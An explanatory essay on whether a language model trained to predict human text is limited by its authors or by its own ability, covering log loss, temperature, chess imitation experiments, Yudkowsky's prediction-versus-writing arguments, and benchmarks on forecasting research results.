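# Is a text predictor limited by its authors or by its own ability?

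## What is being asked when people ask how smart a text predictor can get?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given the text before it. Engineers train it on an enormous amount of writing, most of it by people, adjusting its internal numbers (called parameters or weights) to raise the probability of whatever actually came next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude begin this way. They then go through other kinds of training, but they gain much of their knowledge at this first stage.

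The question is how capable a system can become when it is trained only to predict human writing. Such a system seems to have no way of learning more than the writers knew, so the best of them should set its limit, but predicting a brilliant writer also seems to take brilliance. To guess the next line of a great mathematician's proof before reading it, one would have to follow the mathematics about as well as she did. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, about this limit, Sutskever disagreed with the idea, though he granted that "on the surface" prediction looks unable to surpass people.

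Much of the argument about this puzzle comes from running different questions together. Separating them takes a little vocabulary.

### Tokens, bits and temperature

A model predicts text in pieces called tokens, which can be words, parts of words or single characters, depending on the model. One model might split "chessboard" into "chess" and "board".

The training penalty on each token is the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With base-2 logarithms, the penalty is measured in bits. It is 1 bit for a probability of 1/2, 2 bits for 1/4, 10 bits for 1/1024, and zero if the model was certain of the right token. Because probabilities multiply along a text and logarithms add, the penalty for a whole page is the sum of the penalties for its tokens. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) interprets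 the average loss as the average number of bits per token needed to store the text in a code built from the model's probabilities, so a better predictor can compress text into a smaller file.

Suppose that in some chess position, players of a certain level choose the good move 50% of the time, a tempting blunder 30% of the time, and a harmless third move 20% of the time. A predictor that gives exactly those probabilities has an average log loss of 1.49 bits, the lowest possible for anyone who looks only at the position. Spreading the probability evenly over the three moves gives a loss of 1.58 bits. A master who puts 98% on the good move because it is good, and 1% on each of the others, has a loss of 3.34 bits, more than twice the minimum. Log loss measures how well the probabilities match what people do, so favoring good moves doesn't in itself lower it.

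A base model is a model with only this training. Given the text "What is the capital of France?", it may well continue with "What is the capital of Italy?", because such sentences often turn up in lists of quiz questions.

A program writes with a base model by sampling, which means drawing one token at random according to the model's probabilities, adding it to the text, and running the model again on the longer text. In the position above, sampled play would include the blunder in three games out of ten. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) explains a further problem with sampling. In training, the model always predicts the next token from real text, but in sampling, the preceding text fills up with the model's own choices, so later errors build on earlier ones.

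The sampling temperature decides how strongly the program favours the likeliest tokens. It raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.5 the good move in the example rises from 50% to 66% and the blunder falls from 30% to 24%. Near zero the program takes the good move every time, since it was the likeliest to begin with. (Had the blunder been the more popular choice, the program would blunder every time.)

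Conditioning means steering a predictor with the text that comes before the part it will write, which chatbot users know as prompting. "Once upon a time" makes a princess more likely to appear than a plaintiff. In chess, the earlier moves steer the prediction in the same way. Suppose half the players in the example are careful and choose the three moves with probabilities of 80%, 10% and 10%, while the careless half choose them with probabilities of 20%, 50% and 30%. The average is still 50%, 30% and 20%. But a predictor that could tell from the opening which kind of player was moving would have an average loss of only 1.20 bits, compared with 1.49 for one that ignores the opening.

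A calibrated predictor is one whose 40% guesses come true 40% of the time. Log loss pushes models towards calibration, because a model that was regularly overconfident could lower its loss by scaling down its confident guesses. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that a model flexible enough to make this simple correction should end training with little of the error left. As evidence, it reprints OpenAI's plots for GPT-4, which show good calibration on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning (training by reward for results) and worse calibration after it. Two predictors can be equally well calibrated but differ in ability. The predictor that gives everyone 50%, 30% and 20% and the one that recognises careful players are both perfectly calibrated across the whole mix of players, but the second predicts much better.

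### A chess model with weak teachers

Chess suits the question because ratings measure players' skill. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took human games from the free site lichess.org, kept only those between players rated 1000 or less, and trained a network of 50 million parameters to predict them character by character. New players start at 1500 on the rating system they used, so 1000 is weak. The training text consisted of moves and results in ordinary notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", with no picture of the board, statement of the rules or ratings. They trained two more models on games between players rated up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a powerful open-source chess engine, at three reduced settings.

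How good can the model with the 1000 cap be? That depends on which of three things one means.

One question is what the training task rewards. The loss goes down when the network gives more probability to what a 1000-rated player did, blunders included. Skill beyond a 1000 rating can still lower the loss, because someone who understands why a trap is tempting can better foresee who will walk into it. In the invented example, telling careful players from careless ones lowered the loss by more than a quarter of a bit per move. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued on such grounds that predicting an author can be harder than being one. But because the task rewards prediction, a network that had learned the distribution perfectly, sampled at temperature 1, would play the same mixture of good moves and blunders as the people it learned from.

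The question can also be about what a network of a given size actually learns. The lowest loss that any predictor could reach is different from the loss that this network reaches after a given amount of training, and an argument about one tells us little about the other. The forum essay *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* argues that human authorship doesn't rule out superhuman chess in a language model, since the internet also holds games between engines, but it concedes that the architecture may be incapable of learning chess that strong.

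A text predictor can be much weaker than the people whose text it learned from. In *Mixture of Masters*, Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026) started with another chess network of 50 million parameters, trained on Lichess games with no cap on ratings. They trained copies of it further on the games of ten leading grandmasters, including Magnus Carlsen, in collections with an average rating of 2,817. Against Stockfish at its lowest setting, the copies scored between 58% and 66%, counting a draw as half a win, and lost between a quarter and a third of their games. In roughly 13% to 22% of games, a copy produced an illegal move, which counted as a loss. Blocking illegal moves raised the scores of the five best copies by 11 to 15 percentage points, but they still dropped points that no grandmaster would. These grandmasters are about as good as human players get, so the limit must lie in the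 network's size or its training (some of the collections held little more than a thousand games).

The objective doesn't determine what goes on inside the network either. Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, compares training with evolution, which selected people for survival and reproduction but left them able to do algebra without thinking about either. His example from language models is an Anthropic study of how Claude, the company's model, predicts where a line of text will break. The researchers found that the network tracks its position in the line along spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, which would be hard to guess from the definition of log loss.

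A model's output also depends on the prompt and the temperature. At a temperature of 0.001, the chess model with the 1000 cap played at a rating of about 1450 to 1500, several hundred points above every player whose games it had seen. The 1300 model also reached about 1500, but the 1500 model did not get past its cap. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gain to errors cancelling out, because weak players blunder in different ways, so the most common move is often a decent one, and a low temperature selects it. When the 1000 model played Stockfish's level 1, its move at 0.001 was the engine's first choice 29.6% of the time, compared with 22.6% for moves drawn at temperature 1 in the same positions. The difference per move is modest, and the weights were identical in both cases. Zhang and colleagues add that removing errors this way is not evidence that a model finds ideas its authors could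 not have had.

One person might cite the 1500 rating to show that predictors surpass their authors, while another cites the training objective to show that they only copy. Both may be describing the same network correctly.

Such ratings should be compared with care, because Zhang and colleagues gave a model five attempts at a legal move before declaring the game lost, while Frisoni and colleagues allowed only one. Frisoni and colleagues also warn against applying their ratings to other tests. They reused the three capped models as starting points for grandmaster training, and the higher the cap, the better the results. So the level of the players in the training games affected the network, even though it didn't determine how well it played.

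Changing the prompt can change performance as much as changing the temperature does. Maia-2 is a chess network that takes a position and a rating and predicts the move a player of that rating would make. It reads the board directly, so it isn't strictly a text predictor, but it is trained to imitate in the same way. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) collects more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when the rating is set low and finds the best move when it is set high. Maia-2 chose the best move 14.4% of the time under the lowest settings and 89.4% under the highest reported ones.

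The network seems to represent the board about as well at the low setting as at the high one. Jiao and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read 172 chess concepts, such as whether a particular piece is under threat, from the network's internal states. The classifiers were right about 96% of the time at every rating setting. The researchers then retrained only the network's final layer, which holds 8.2% of the parameters, and the network's accuracy under the lowest settings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Even a final layer trained only on internal states from the highest setting reached 80.0%. The information needed for the stronger move was therefore already in the internal states when the network was playing like a beginner.

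Several features of the experiment limit how far its result generalises. It used positions where the rating setting was known to make a difference. The retraining used the right answers and a separate final layer for each of 71 concepts, and a layer trained on one concept did poorly on the others. Jiao and colleagues also do not claim that language models behave the same way. But the result shows that what a predictor writes under one prompt can be a bad guide to what the network contains.

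### Who thinks what, and why it matters

People who disagree about the ceiling on language models tend to hold one of three positions. Some think the authors set the limit, because a model that learns from human text can at best match the cleverest people who wrote it. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* describes a party guest who made this claim and dropped it a few minutes later, and *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) describes its writer's own long confusion on the point. Others think the model's own ability sets the limit. A model can follow what its authors were doing up to the level it has reached, and beyond that it copies only how their writing sounds. Still others think that neither is a real barrier, and that one could ask a good enough predictor what someone wiser than anyone who has lived would say, as Sutskever suggested to Patel.

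How smart a pure text predictor can get matters less for forecasting what a particular product will do. A commenter under Yudkowsky's essay called the question academic as early as 2024, because developers were by then adding machine-written data and several further kinds of training, so hardly anyone used a pure predictor. The question matters more for understanding what each stage of training contributes, since the later stages start from what prediction has already built. It also matters for some proposals for making advanced AI safe, which rely on systems that only imitate people and expect them to stay near human level.

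## Does the training task stop rewarding ability once the model matches its authors?

Training works by removing loss, and a model that can write as well as its authors can still have a lot of loss left, because writing like someone is easier than predicting what that person will write. People who expect a text predictor to level off near human ability often assume that such a model has none left.

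### What the loss consists of

Take one point in a text. Let p(x) be the probability that the author writes the token x next, given everything before it, and let q(x) be the probability that the model gives to x. When x turns up, the model pays log₂(1/q(x)) bits. Since x turns up with probability p(x), the expected log loss is the sum, over all tokens, of p(x) log₂(1/q(x)). A little algebra splits it in two:

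expected log loss = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x)) + Σ p(x) log₂(p(x)/q(x))

The sum that contains only p is the author's entropy given the context. It measures how unpredictable the author remains to a reader who has seen the text so far and knows the right probabilities. Training changes q, which isn't in this sum, so training can't reduce it.

The sum that contains both p and q is the divergence between author and model (the Kullback–Leibler divergence). It is the number of bits that the model's wrong probabilities add to the loss. It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p for every token. (The logarithm curves downwards, so the average of log₂(q/p) can't exceed the logarithm of the average of q/p, and the average of q/p is at most 1.) Training lowers the loss by shrinking this divergence.

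In the chess position described earlier, the entropy is 1.49 bits. Spreading the probability evenly adds a divergence of 0.10 bits, and the master's near-certainty about the good move adds 1.85 bits. Training could remove either divergence, but not the entropy.

This entropy measures how unpredictable the next part of a text is given what came before, which can differ from how uncertain the author was. Someone copying a phone number from a business card has no doubt about the next digit, but a reader who sees only the digits already written has to treat it as nearly random. When the earlier text contains information that would help predict what comes next and the model fails to use it, the extra loss counts as divergence. Once the opening of the chess game counts as earlier text, the entropy falls to 1.20 bits, and a model that ignores the opening has almost 0.3 bits of divergence on top.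 An engineer looking at its loss of 1.49 bits couldn't tell how much came from chance and how much from the model's lack of skill.

The loss keeps rewarding ability as long as the earlier text holds clues that the model can't yet use. Whether it stops at the authors' level depends on whether that level of ability is enough to use all of them.

### Text that is harder to predict than to write

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky collected kinds of text that a model clearly can't predict well just by matching its authors' ability. One is a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes.

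Suppose each prime is 512 binary digits long, or about 155 decimal digits. The list is easy to write, since a computer can find two such primes and multiply them almost instantly. The predictor sees the product and has to give probabilities for the digits of the first prime. The product determines both primes but not which one the writer put first, so the entropy of the first prime given the product is at most one bit. But to find that prime, the predictor has to factor a number of about 1,024 binary digits, and banks and websites once relied on the difficulty of doing that to keep their traffic secret.

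A predictor that can't factor can do little better than spread its probability evenly over all primes of the right length. Roughly one in 355 numbers of this size is prime, which leaves about 2^502.5 candidates, and knowing the size of the product saves less than a bit. The predictor's loss on the first prime is therefore about 502 bits. That is 3.2 bits per decimal digit, compared with 3.3 for a random digit. If it sampled a continuation, it would write a plausible but wrong 155-digit number.

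Once the first prime is on the page, a predictor that can do long division on numbers that long can divide the product by it to get the second, so its loss on the second prime is almost zero. For a predictor that can't divide, the second prime adds about 502 bits. The loss on the whole line is therefore about 1,005 bits without division, 502 with it, and at most one bit for a predictor that can factor the product, even though the person who wrote the list only had to multiply.

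Yudkowsky's other artificial case uses hash functions, which turn a text of any length into a short string. A good hash is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from it other than trying one candidate after another. A page that prints the hash and then the original text takes a moment to produce, but the text is practically impossible to predict from the hash. The difficulty comes from the order, since if the text came first, the predictor would only need to compute the hash, as the author did.

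Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write when its author is reporting something. A scientist runs an experiment and writes down what happened, while a model that has read only the introduction and methods has to predict the results. Yudkowsky says that news stories record events that perhaps no human could have foreseen. He also mentions text that its author spent hours polishing but the model has to predict in a single pass.

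*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives a medical example that it credits to Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares. Doctors are recording cases of a new disease that none of them understands. A doctor who sees a bat farmer come in with a cough and later develop a fever only has to write down what happened. A model that has to predict the word "fever" can make some progress from the fact that coughs and fevers often occur together, but to keep improving it needs something like a theory of the disease.

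Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate their version of the argument with numbers in *Aren’t AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, a page on their book's website. A report describes a patient with sudden confusion and tremors and then gives the level of ammonia in the blood. The doctor only had to read that level from the laboratory result, but the model has to predict it. The model gives "elevated" 70% and "normal" 20%, and the report turns out to read "normal". The loss on that word is 2.3 bits, compared with 0.5 if the word had been "elevated", and training then slightly strengthens whatever in the network had favoured "normal".

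This argument works only if the earlier part of the report contains some clue to the ammonia level. If it contains none, the uncertainty is all entropy and no medical skill will reduce the loss. But there is no reason to expect the report to contain only clues that the doctors understood. *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023) similarly argues that a model trained on people's records of events in the sky could conceivably find cycles that the record keepers had missed.

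Predicting a mistake takes more knowledge than making it. A tired writer slips without trying, but a predictor would need to know the writer's habits, and usually the right answer, to foresee the slip. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who plays an error-prone character without being error-prone herself. His most extreme example is a person making up nonsense words, who says "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa" and then "mongo". The speaker could have said anything, so a mind able to give "mongo" a probability of 20% would need extraordinary knowledge of the speaker.

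### From a hard task to a capable model

Yudkowsky concluded that GPT models are training on a harder task than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment under the essay that the difficulty of predicting the internet isn't capped at human level, but he thought the comparison was confused because brains learn by prediction too. On the theory of predictive coding, which *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* describes, a brain keeps guessing what the senses will deliver next and adjusts its connections when it guesses wrong. Kulveit pointed out that doing this perfectly would also mean understanding everything in the observable universe. A friend of his had analysed collision data for the paper that announced the Higgs boson, which required a predictive model of what very complicated detectors would record. If neither task has an upper limit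 on difficulty, we can't use difficulty to judge which learner is more able.

Kulveit's more important objection is that what a loss function rewards is weak evidence of what a system with limited resources will learn, because such a system has to use its computation where it gains most. He divided human errors into systematic and random ones. Often the simplest way to predict a systematic error is to reproduce the process that led the person to it, which takes no more ability than the person had. Predicting a random error is like predicting lottery numbers. Some people try to do that, but the difficulty of the task is no evidence of how intelligent they are.

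Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, made a similar objection with a game. Imagine rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a system that anyone able to factor large enough products of primes could break. Playing perfectly means breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of the time has shown nothing, since it would do that by moving at random. Christiano's conclusion was that the difficulty of a task means little for a system that is nowhere near the top of it. He guessed that reaching GPT-4's loss on GPT-4's task is much easier than doing as well as a human at the human one. (He also raised the possibility that a model gets much of its ability by copying the reasoning steps people write down.)

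Unlike most text, Christiano's game and the list of primes give a model almost no reward for being slightly better at them. A model that knows slightly more number theory than another still has a loss of 502 bits until it can factor. Training changes a network's weights in small steps that each lower the loss a little, so a reward that requires a large gain in ability, with almost no reward along the way, has little effect on training. In medicine, by contrast, a model that understands slightly more about livers will predict a large number of reports slightly better. Whether there is a ceiling depends on whether small improvements still lower the loss around the level of human experts, and the list of primes is a poor test of that.

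Yudkowsky replied to these criticisms that he had only been rebutting the argument that an AI trained to imitate human text can't need abilities that humans lack. He agreed that the AI's task isn't harder than the human one when both are done perfectly, and said he hadn't meant that it was. His defenders in the comments read him as claiming only that the loss keeps rewarding improvement above human level. One of them described skilled Google engineers who had thought that even enormous networks must stop at human intelligence because the internet is human-level, and who changed their minds when they heard the hash example.

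Read this way, the claim is correct, and Kulveit accepted it from the start. But it is modest. Another commenter observed that the same is true of practically any task, including calculating digits of pi. The claim removes one reason to expect a ceiling but leaves open how far any actual network will get.

Some evidence suggests that networks can fall well short of what the loss rewards. Raghunathan's *The Creative Limits of Next-token Prediction*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, reports results on small artificial tasks in which a model has to plan ahead while making random choices. Models that learned one token at a time failed to plan, while methods that train on several tokens at once did very well. A perfect next-token predictor would have succeeded, because its probabilities for each token would already account for everything that could follow. So the failure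 came from what the networks learned when trained one token at a time, which is the gap Kulveit described between what the loss rewards and what networks learn.

### People try the next-token task

On ordinary web text, people can be compared with models at the training task itself. In 2022 researchers, several of them at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a website where players read the beginning of a random web document and guessed the next token. The site then showed the real token and asked for the one after it. Redwood staff and advisers took part, along with members of a Facebook group who were paid $30 an hour.

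*Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* reports an experiment in which 60 people made 18,530 guesses at the next token and got 29% right. GPT-3, a large OpenAI model from 2020, got 49% right on the same data. A model with 125 million parameters beat every player except one, who had guessed only 70 tokens. Practice did not help much, as the seven players who made more than 500 guesses scored between 26% and 32%.

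Picking the likeliest token differs slightly from the training task, which is to assign probabilities to tokens. The researchers therefore ran a second game, using an approach Christiano had suggested, in which players judged which of two tokens was the real next one and how sure they were. Across 1,640 comparisons, people did worse than a two-layer toy model. This result is less reliable than the first game's because players could choose only among eleven ratios, some found the scoring confusing, and the calculation assumed that everyone had the same probabilities in mind.

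Models had passed people at next-token prediction by 2022, probably years earlier, and larger models were still doing better than smaller ones. So the loss was still rewarding ability beyond the human level. Yet GPT-3 was not a better writer than the people it beat at prediction. Much of what lowers the loss is knowing how often writers choose "but" over "however", where they put commas, and which of several equally good sentences they are likely to start. A writer doesn't need those probabilities, because one good way to continue is enough.

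As an invented example, suppose a page has 500 tokens, ten of which carry its argument. A model that does a tenth of a bit better than a human reader on each of the other 490 gains 49 bits. It could then do four bits worse on each of the ten important tokens and still be nine bits ahead. The Redwood experimenters concluded that a network trained only to write coherently could use all its capacity for that, so it would write better and predict worse than a text predictor with the same number of parameters.

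### Guessing research results before reading them

Research findings are a better test than web pages in general, because the tokens that matter there are the ones people care about. Yudkowsky also uses them as an example. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called BrainBench from abstracts that the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2023. For each of 200 abstracts, neuroscientists wrote a second version that kept the background and methods but changed the result, for instance by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. The test taker has to pick the real version, so guessing would be right about half the time.

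The 171 human experts whose answers passed the quality checks averaged 63.4%. Most were doctoral students, postdocs and academic staff. Counting only answers from the fifth who rated themselves most expert on the item raised the average to 66.2%. The language models averaged 81.4%, and every one beat the human average. Luo and colleagues didn't ask the models questions, but computed how surprising each version was to the model and took the less surprising one as its choice, which makes this nearly a direct measurement of the training loss. Base models did better than versions of the same models tuned for conversation, and models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones.

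Luo and colleagues checked whether the models had already seen the abstracts. A standard test for memorised passages flagged the Gettysburg Address but not the abstracts. The models did no better on papers from early 2023 than on later ones. A small model trained from scratch on published neuroscience, without the test items or any preprints, also beat the experts.

It's less clear what information the models were using. Their scores fell sharply when they were given only the sentences with the altered results, so the rest of the abstract was helping. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that models combine findings with methods and background. But scientists write abstracts after they know how the study came out, and an opening sentence can hint at the result. The experts read the same sentences, so such hints alone don't explain why they scored lower than the models. *Beyond Human-Like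 Processing* (2024) found that models trained on reversed text, which processed the results before the methods, also did very well on BrainBench. Models may therefore be good at recognizing which results and methods belong together without being able to predict the outcome of a new experiment, which is what a scientist would want from them.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, gave models descriptions of two competing ideas from AI papers and asked which one had won on more benchmarks. Without further training, models including OpenAI's o3 scored around 50%. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the winner whichever idea came first, so random guessing would have scored 25%. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict the winner and gave it a tool for looking up earlier papers. It scored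 77% on 1,585 pairs, each with at least one idea published after the model's training data ended.

Twenty-five researchers in natural language processing judged 45 of the harder pairs, with five experts to each pair. Their majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the trained system was right on 29 (64.4%). Picking the best expert on each topic after the fact gave 27 (60.0%), so the system led the best experts by two pairs. Its lead over the majority vote was larger but still rests on a small sample. The effect of the training matters more to the argument than the exact margin. GPT-4.1 had already been trained on a great deal of research literature and did poorly, but it became good at the task when it was trained to predict verdicts that experiments had settled.

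*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, without web search, on 405 questions from physics, chemistry and biology papers published after March 2025. Some questions were multiple choice, and others asked for an explanation or a number. The models, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, got between 14% and 26% right. Human experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%, so the best models did slightly better than the experts, though both got most questions wrong.

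The experts were much better at knowing which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they rated impossible to settle without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they rated most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever confidence they stated. On BrainBench, by contrast, models were right more often when the gap in surprise between the two versions was large. The difference may be partly due to method, because SciPredict asked chat models to state their confidence in words, and Luo and colleagues had warned that answers to prompts can be less reliable than the underlying probabilities. The difference also fits the GPT-4 plots mentioned earlier, in which calibration got worse after reinforcement learning.

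Much newer models can predict the results of machine-learning experiments to a useful but limited extent. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026), three models proposed and ran 288 changes to programs for eight data-science competitions, half meant to improve the score and half to worsen it. Five models, including GPT-6 Astra, then predicted the new score from the code and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.7 with the real changes (an R² of 0.49). It predicted nearly everything on the task of classifying toxic comments, but much less on recognising dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes. No human engineers made the same predictions, so the study doesn't show whether the models are better or worse than people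 at this.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how a representative sample of Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments, then compared the simulated groups to estimate 476 effects. The estimates correlated at 0.85 with the real effects and were at least as good as human forecasters' predictions. GPT-4 made them by imitating ordinary respondents, none of whom could have said what the experiment would find.

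Results for Yudkowsky's news case are also mixed. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) tested models on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The strongest models scored better than the site's general crowd but clearly worse than a group of forecasters with good track records. Models have improved since. In July 2026 *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* reported Scott Alexander's view that AI had reached the level of the best human forecasters, but its writer gave no more than a 15% chance that AI would soon be far better than the best humans.

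## What does a predictor write when the author is smarter than it is?

Much of a model's training text comes from people who know more than the model has learned so far. The model still has to give probabilities for their next words, and sampling from those probabilities can produce text that reads like an expert's answer. How often that answer is right depends on what the model could have worked out for itself. The argument for this was first made about chess, before today's language models existed.

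### Predicting a chess champion

In October 2008, Yudkowsky published two blog posts, *Expected Creative Surprises* and *Belief in Intelligence*, about what a weak chess player can know about a strong one. He played perhaps two games a year, and he imagined facing Garry Kasparov, the former world champion. If he could predict every one of Kasparov's moves exactly, he would be at least as good as Kasparov, because he could play whatever move he predicted Kasparov would make in his position. In fact, he would have to be superhuman, since he would also have to predict Kasparov's mistakes, which is more a problem of psychology than of chess.

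A predictor that gets all of Kasparov's moves right can play as well as he does, provided it also succeeds in positions it hasn't seen before. A network that had memorised his published games could recite them without being able to play. So anyone who plays worse than Kasparov can't predict all of his moves in new positions. In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019) gives a short proof by contradiction of the same point. If a person could accurately predict the decisions of a system smarter than any person, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the system. The proof rules out only exact and consistent prediction, and Yampolskiy adds that better-than-random guessing is still possible.

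Yudkowsky could make some guesses about Kasparov's moves. Kasparov was more likely to open by advancing the pawn in front of his king than the one in front of his king's knight. He wouldn't allow checkmate on the next move. He probably wouldn't leave his queen where it could be taken, though he might have a reason for the sacrifice that a weak player would miss. Yudkowsky was more confident that Kasparov would win than he was about almost any single move.

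To separate forecasts of moves from forecasts of outcomes, *Belief in Intelligence* adds Mr. G, a grandmaster who is very good but not in the running for world champion. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell Mr. G's play from Kasparov's, so in any given position he would assign the same probabilities to Kasparov's next move as to Mr. G's. Yet he would expect Kasparov to win a game between them. His belief that Kasparov is better is a belief about how the game will end. Similarly, a passenger in a strange city may not know which way a friend will turn at any junction but can be confident that they will reach the airport. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point about Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, whose programmers couldn't foresee its moves but knew that it would try to win.

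A reader who is almost certain that a great mathematician's proof will reach its theorem can still have little idea of the next line, and that certainty doesn't help the reader write it.

Yudkowsky then imagined a computer that picks its moves at random, using the probabilities he would give to Kasparov's moves. He called it RYK, for Randomized Yudkowsky-Kasparov. Sampling from a language model at temperature 1 works the same way. RYK contains no chess skill beyond Yudkowsky's own, and it plays far worse than he does, because he would always make the best move he could see and RYK makes it only some of the time. On every turn, he would give the same probabilities to RYK's moves as to Kasparov's, but he would easily beat RYK and lose badly to Kasparov.

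RYK can play dreadful moves that Kasparov would never make, even if the weak player's guesses are well calibrated. Some commenters saw this as a contradiction, because they thought a well-calibrated guesser would give such moves no probability. But calibration only concerns how often guesses come true across a whole group of cases. Suppose that on each turn the weak player gives a total of 3% to moves that look like blunders to him, and that Kasparov makes such a move on 3% of his turns. The guesses are then calibrated, and over a 40-move game Kasparov and RYK each have about a 70% chance of making at least one of these moves. But Kasparov picks the ones that work, such as a queen sacrifice that wins ten moves later, while RYK picks from everything that looks like a blunder to a weak player, and most of those moves are blunders.

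The weak player predicts that Kasparov will win, but his guesses about single moves, multiplied together, imply that Kasparov will often blunder and lose. Yudkowsky explains that the player can hold both forecasts because he isn't logically omniscient and doesn't keep a probability for every possible game in his head. A perfect predictor's probabilities for single moves would agree with its forecast of the result, so sampling from them would produce chess that is as strong as Kasparov's and wins as often.

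### A question with four options

Suppose an author always answers multiple-choice questions correctly. The predictor can't tell for sure which of four options is right, and gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. It is calibrated, so over many such questions the author chooses the option rated 0.4 in 40% of cases, the one rated 0.3 in 30%, and so on. Because the author is never wrong, the probability that the author will choose an option is also the probability that it is correct. Predicting the author is therefore the same problem as answering the question.

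A program that samples its answer picks the option rated 0.4 in 40% of cases and is right in 40% of those, which adds 16 percentage points to its accuracy. The other three options add 9, 4 and 1 points, so sampling is right 30% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing at random. A program that always takes the likeliest option is right 40% of the time, while the author is right 100% of the time.

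No other way of choosing does better than 40%. Any rule that turns these probabilities into one answer picks each option some share of the time, so its score is a weighted average of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, which can't exceed 40%. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, the program picks the options about 53%, 30%, 13% and 3% of the time and is right in 33% of cases.

The predictor's average loss on these answers is 1.85 bits, only a little better than the 2 bits it would get by giving every option equal probability. The question determines the answer, so the entropy is zero and all 1.85 bits are divergence, which training could in principle remove. But the predictor can't write better answers until training has removed some of that divergence.

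The calculation takes only one fact about the author's skill, which is that the author gets these questions right. The predictor's figure would be the same 40% for a schoolteacher or a Nobel laureate who got them all right.

A low temperature helps less here than it did for the chess models with weak teachers, where it cancelled out some of the players' mistakes. In the four-option case the author makes no mistakes, and the predictor's probability is spread across the options only because it lacks knowledge. A low temperature adds ten percentage points by stopping the program from picking options that the predictor rates as worse, but it can't supply the missing knowledge.

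One commenter under *Expected Creative Surprises* was surprised that emulating a stronger player could work worse than emulating oneself. The four options show how this can happen. If the predictor were predicting its own choice of answer, it would give the first option a probability of 1, and sampling would be right 40% of the time. Sampling its prediction of an expert at temperature 1 is right only 30% of the time, because the predictor is unsure what the expert would answer and sometimes picks options it considers less likely.

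These wrong answers sound as confident as the expert's. An expert who knows that the answer is C writes "The answer is therefore C", and a predictor trained on such text learns to give that wording a high probability. If it gave half its probability to "I'm not sure, but" where the author always writes "The answer is therefore", its loss would be one bit higher each time, and training would reduce that probability. After training, it writes "The answer is therefore" with near certainty and then samples one of the four letters, which is wrong about 70 times in 100.

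The predictor's probabilities still reflect its doubt, but a reader can't see that from a single answer. If the reader sampled the same question a hundred times, the answers would split roughly 40, 30, 20 and 10, which would show that the predictor was unsure. If the text continues after the answer letter, the predictor has to continue a page on which an expert has apparently just chosen, say, B, and the most likely continuation is a fluent set of reasons for B.

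### Why the style comes first

A predictor usually learns to write in an expert's style long before it can give answers as good as the expert's, because most of the tokens in an expert's text don't depend on expertise, and together those tokens account for most of the loss.

In an invented example, a 100-token passage from a mathematics paper has five tokens that carry the insight, such as the name of the lemma that makes the proof work, and 95 ordinary ones. Early in training, the model's loss is 3 bits on each ordinary token and 10 bits on each of the five. If it learns how such passages usually run (the grammar, the notation, phrases like "it suffices to show"), its loss on each ordinary token falls to 1 bit, which saves 190 bits in total. If it learns the mathematics, its loss on each of the five falls to 1 bit, which saves 45 bits in total.

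The model could save 9 bits on each mathematical token and only 2 on each ordinary one. But there are nineteen times as many ordinary tokens, so style accounts for about 81% of the 235 bits the model could save on this passage. Learning the style also helps with other passages. "It suffices to show" appears in many proofs, and learning when to expect it lowers the loss on all of them. If only one passage in a hundred depends on this particular lemma, understanding it saves an average of less than half a bit per passage. A network with limited capacity therefore gains most by learning the style first.

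A model that has learned all of the style and none of the mathematics has a loss of 145 bits on this passage, down from 335. Its samples read like a mathematics paper, but they almost always name the wrong lemma. Anyone who judges the model by how its writing sounds will overrate it. The overall loss can also make the model look better than it is, because the model has already achieved four fifths of the possible reduction.

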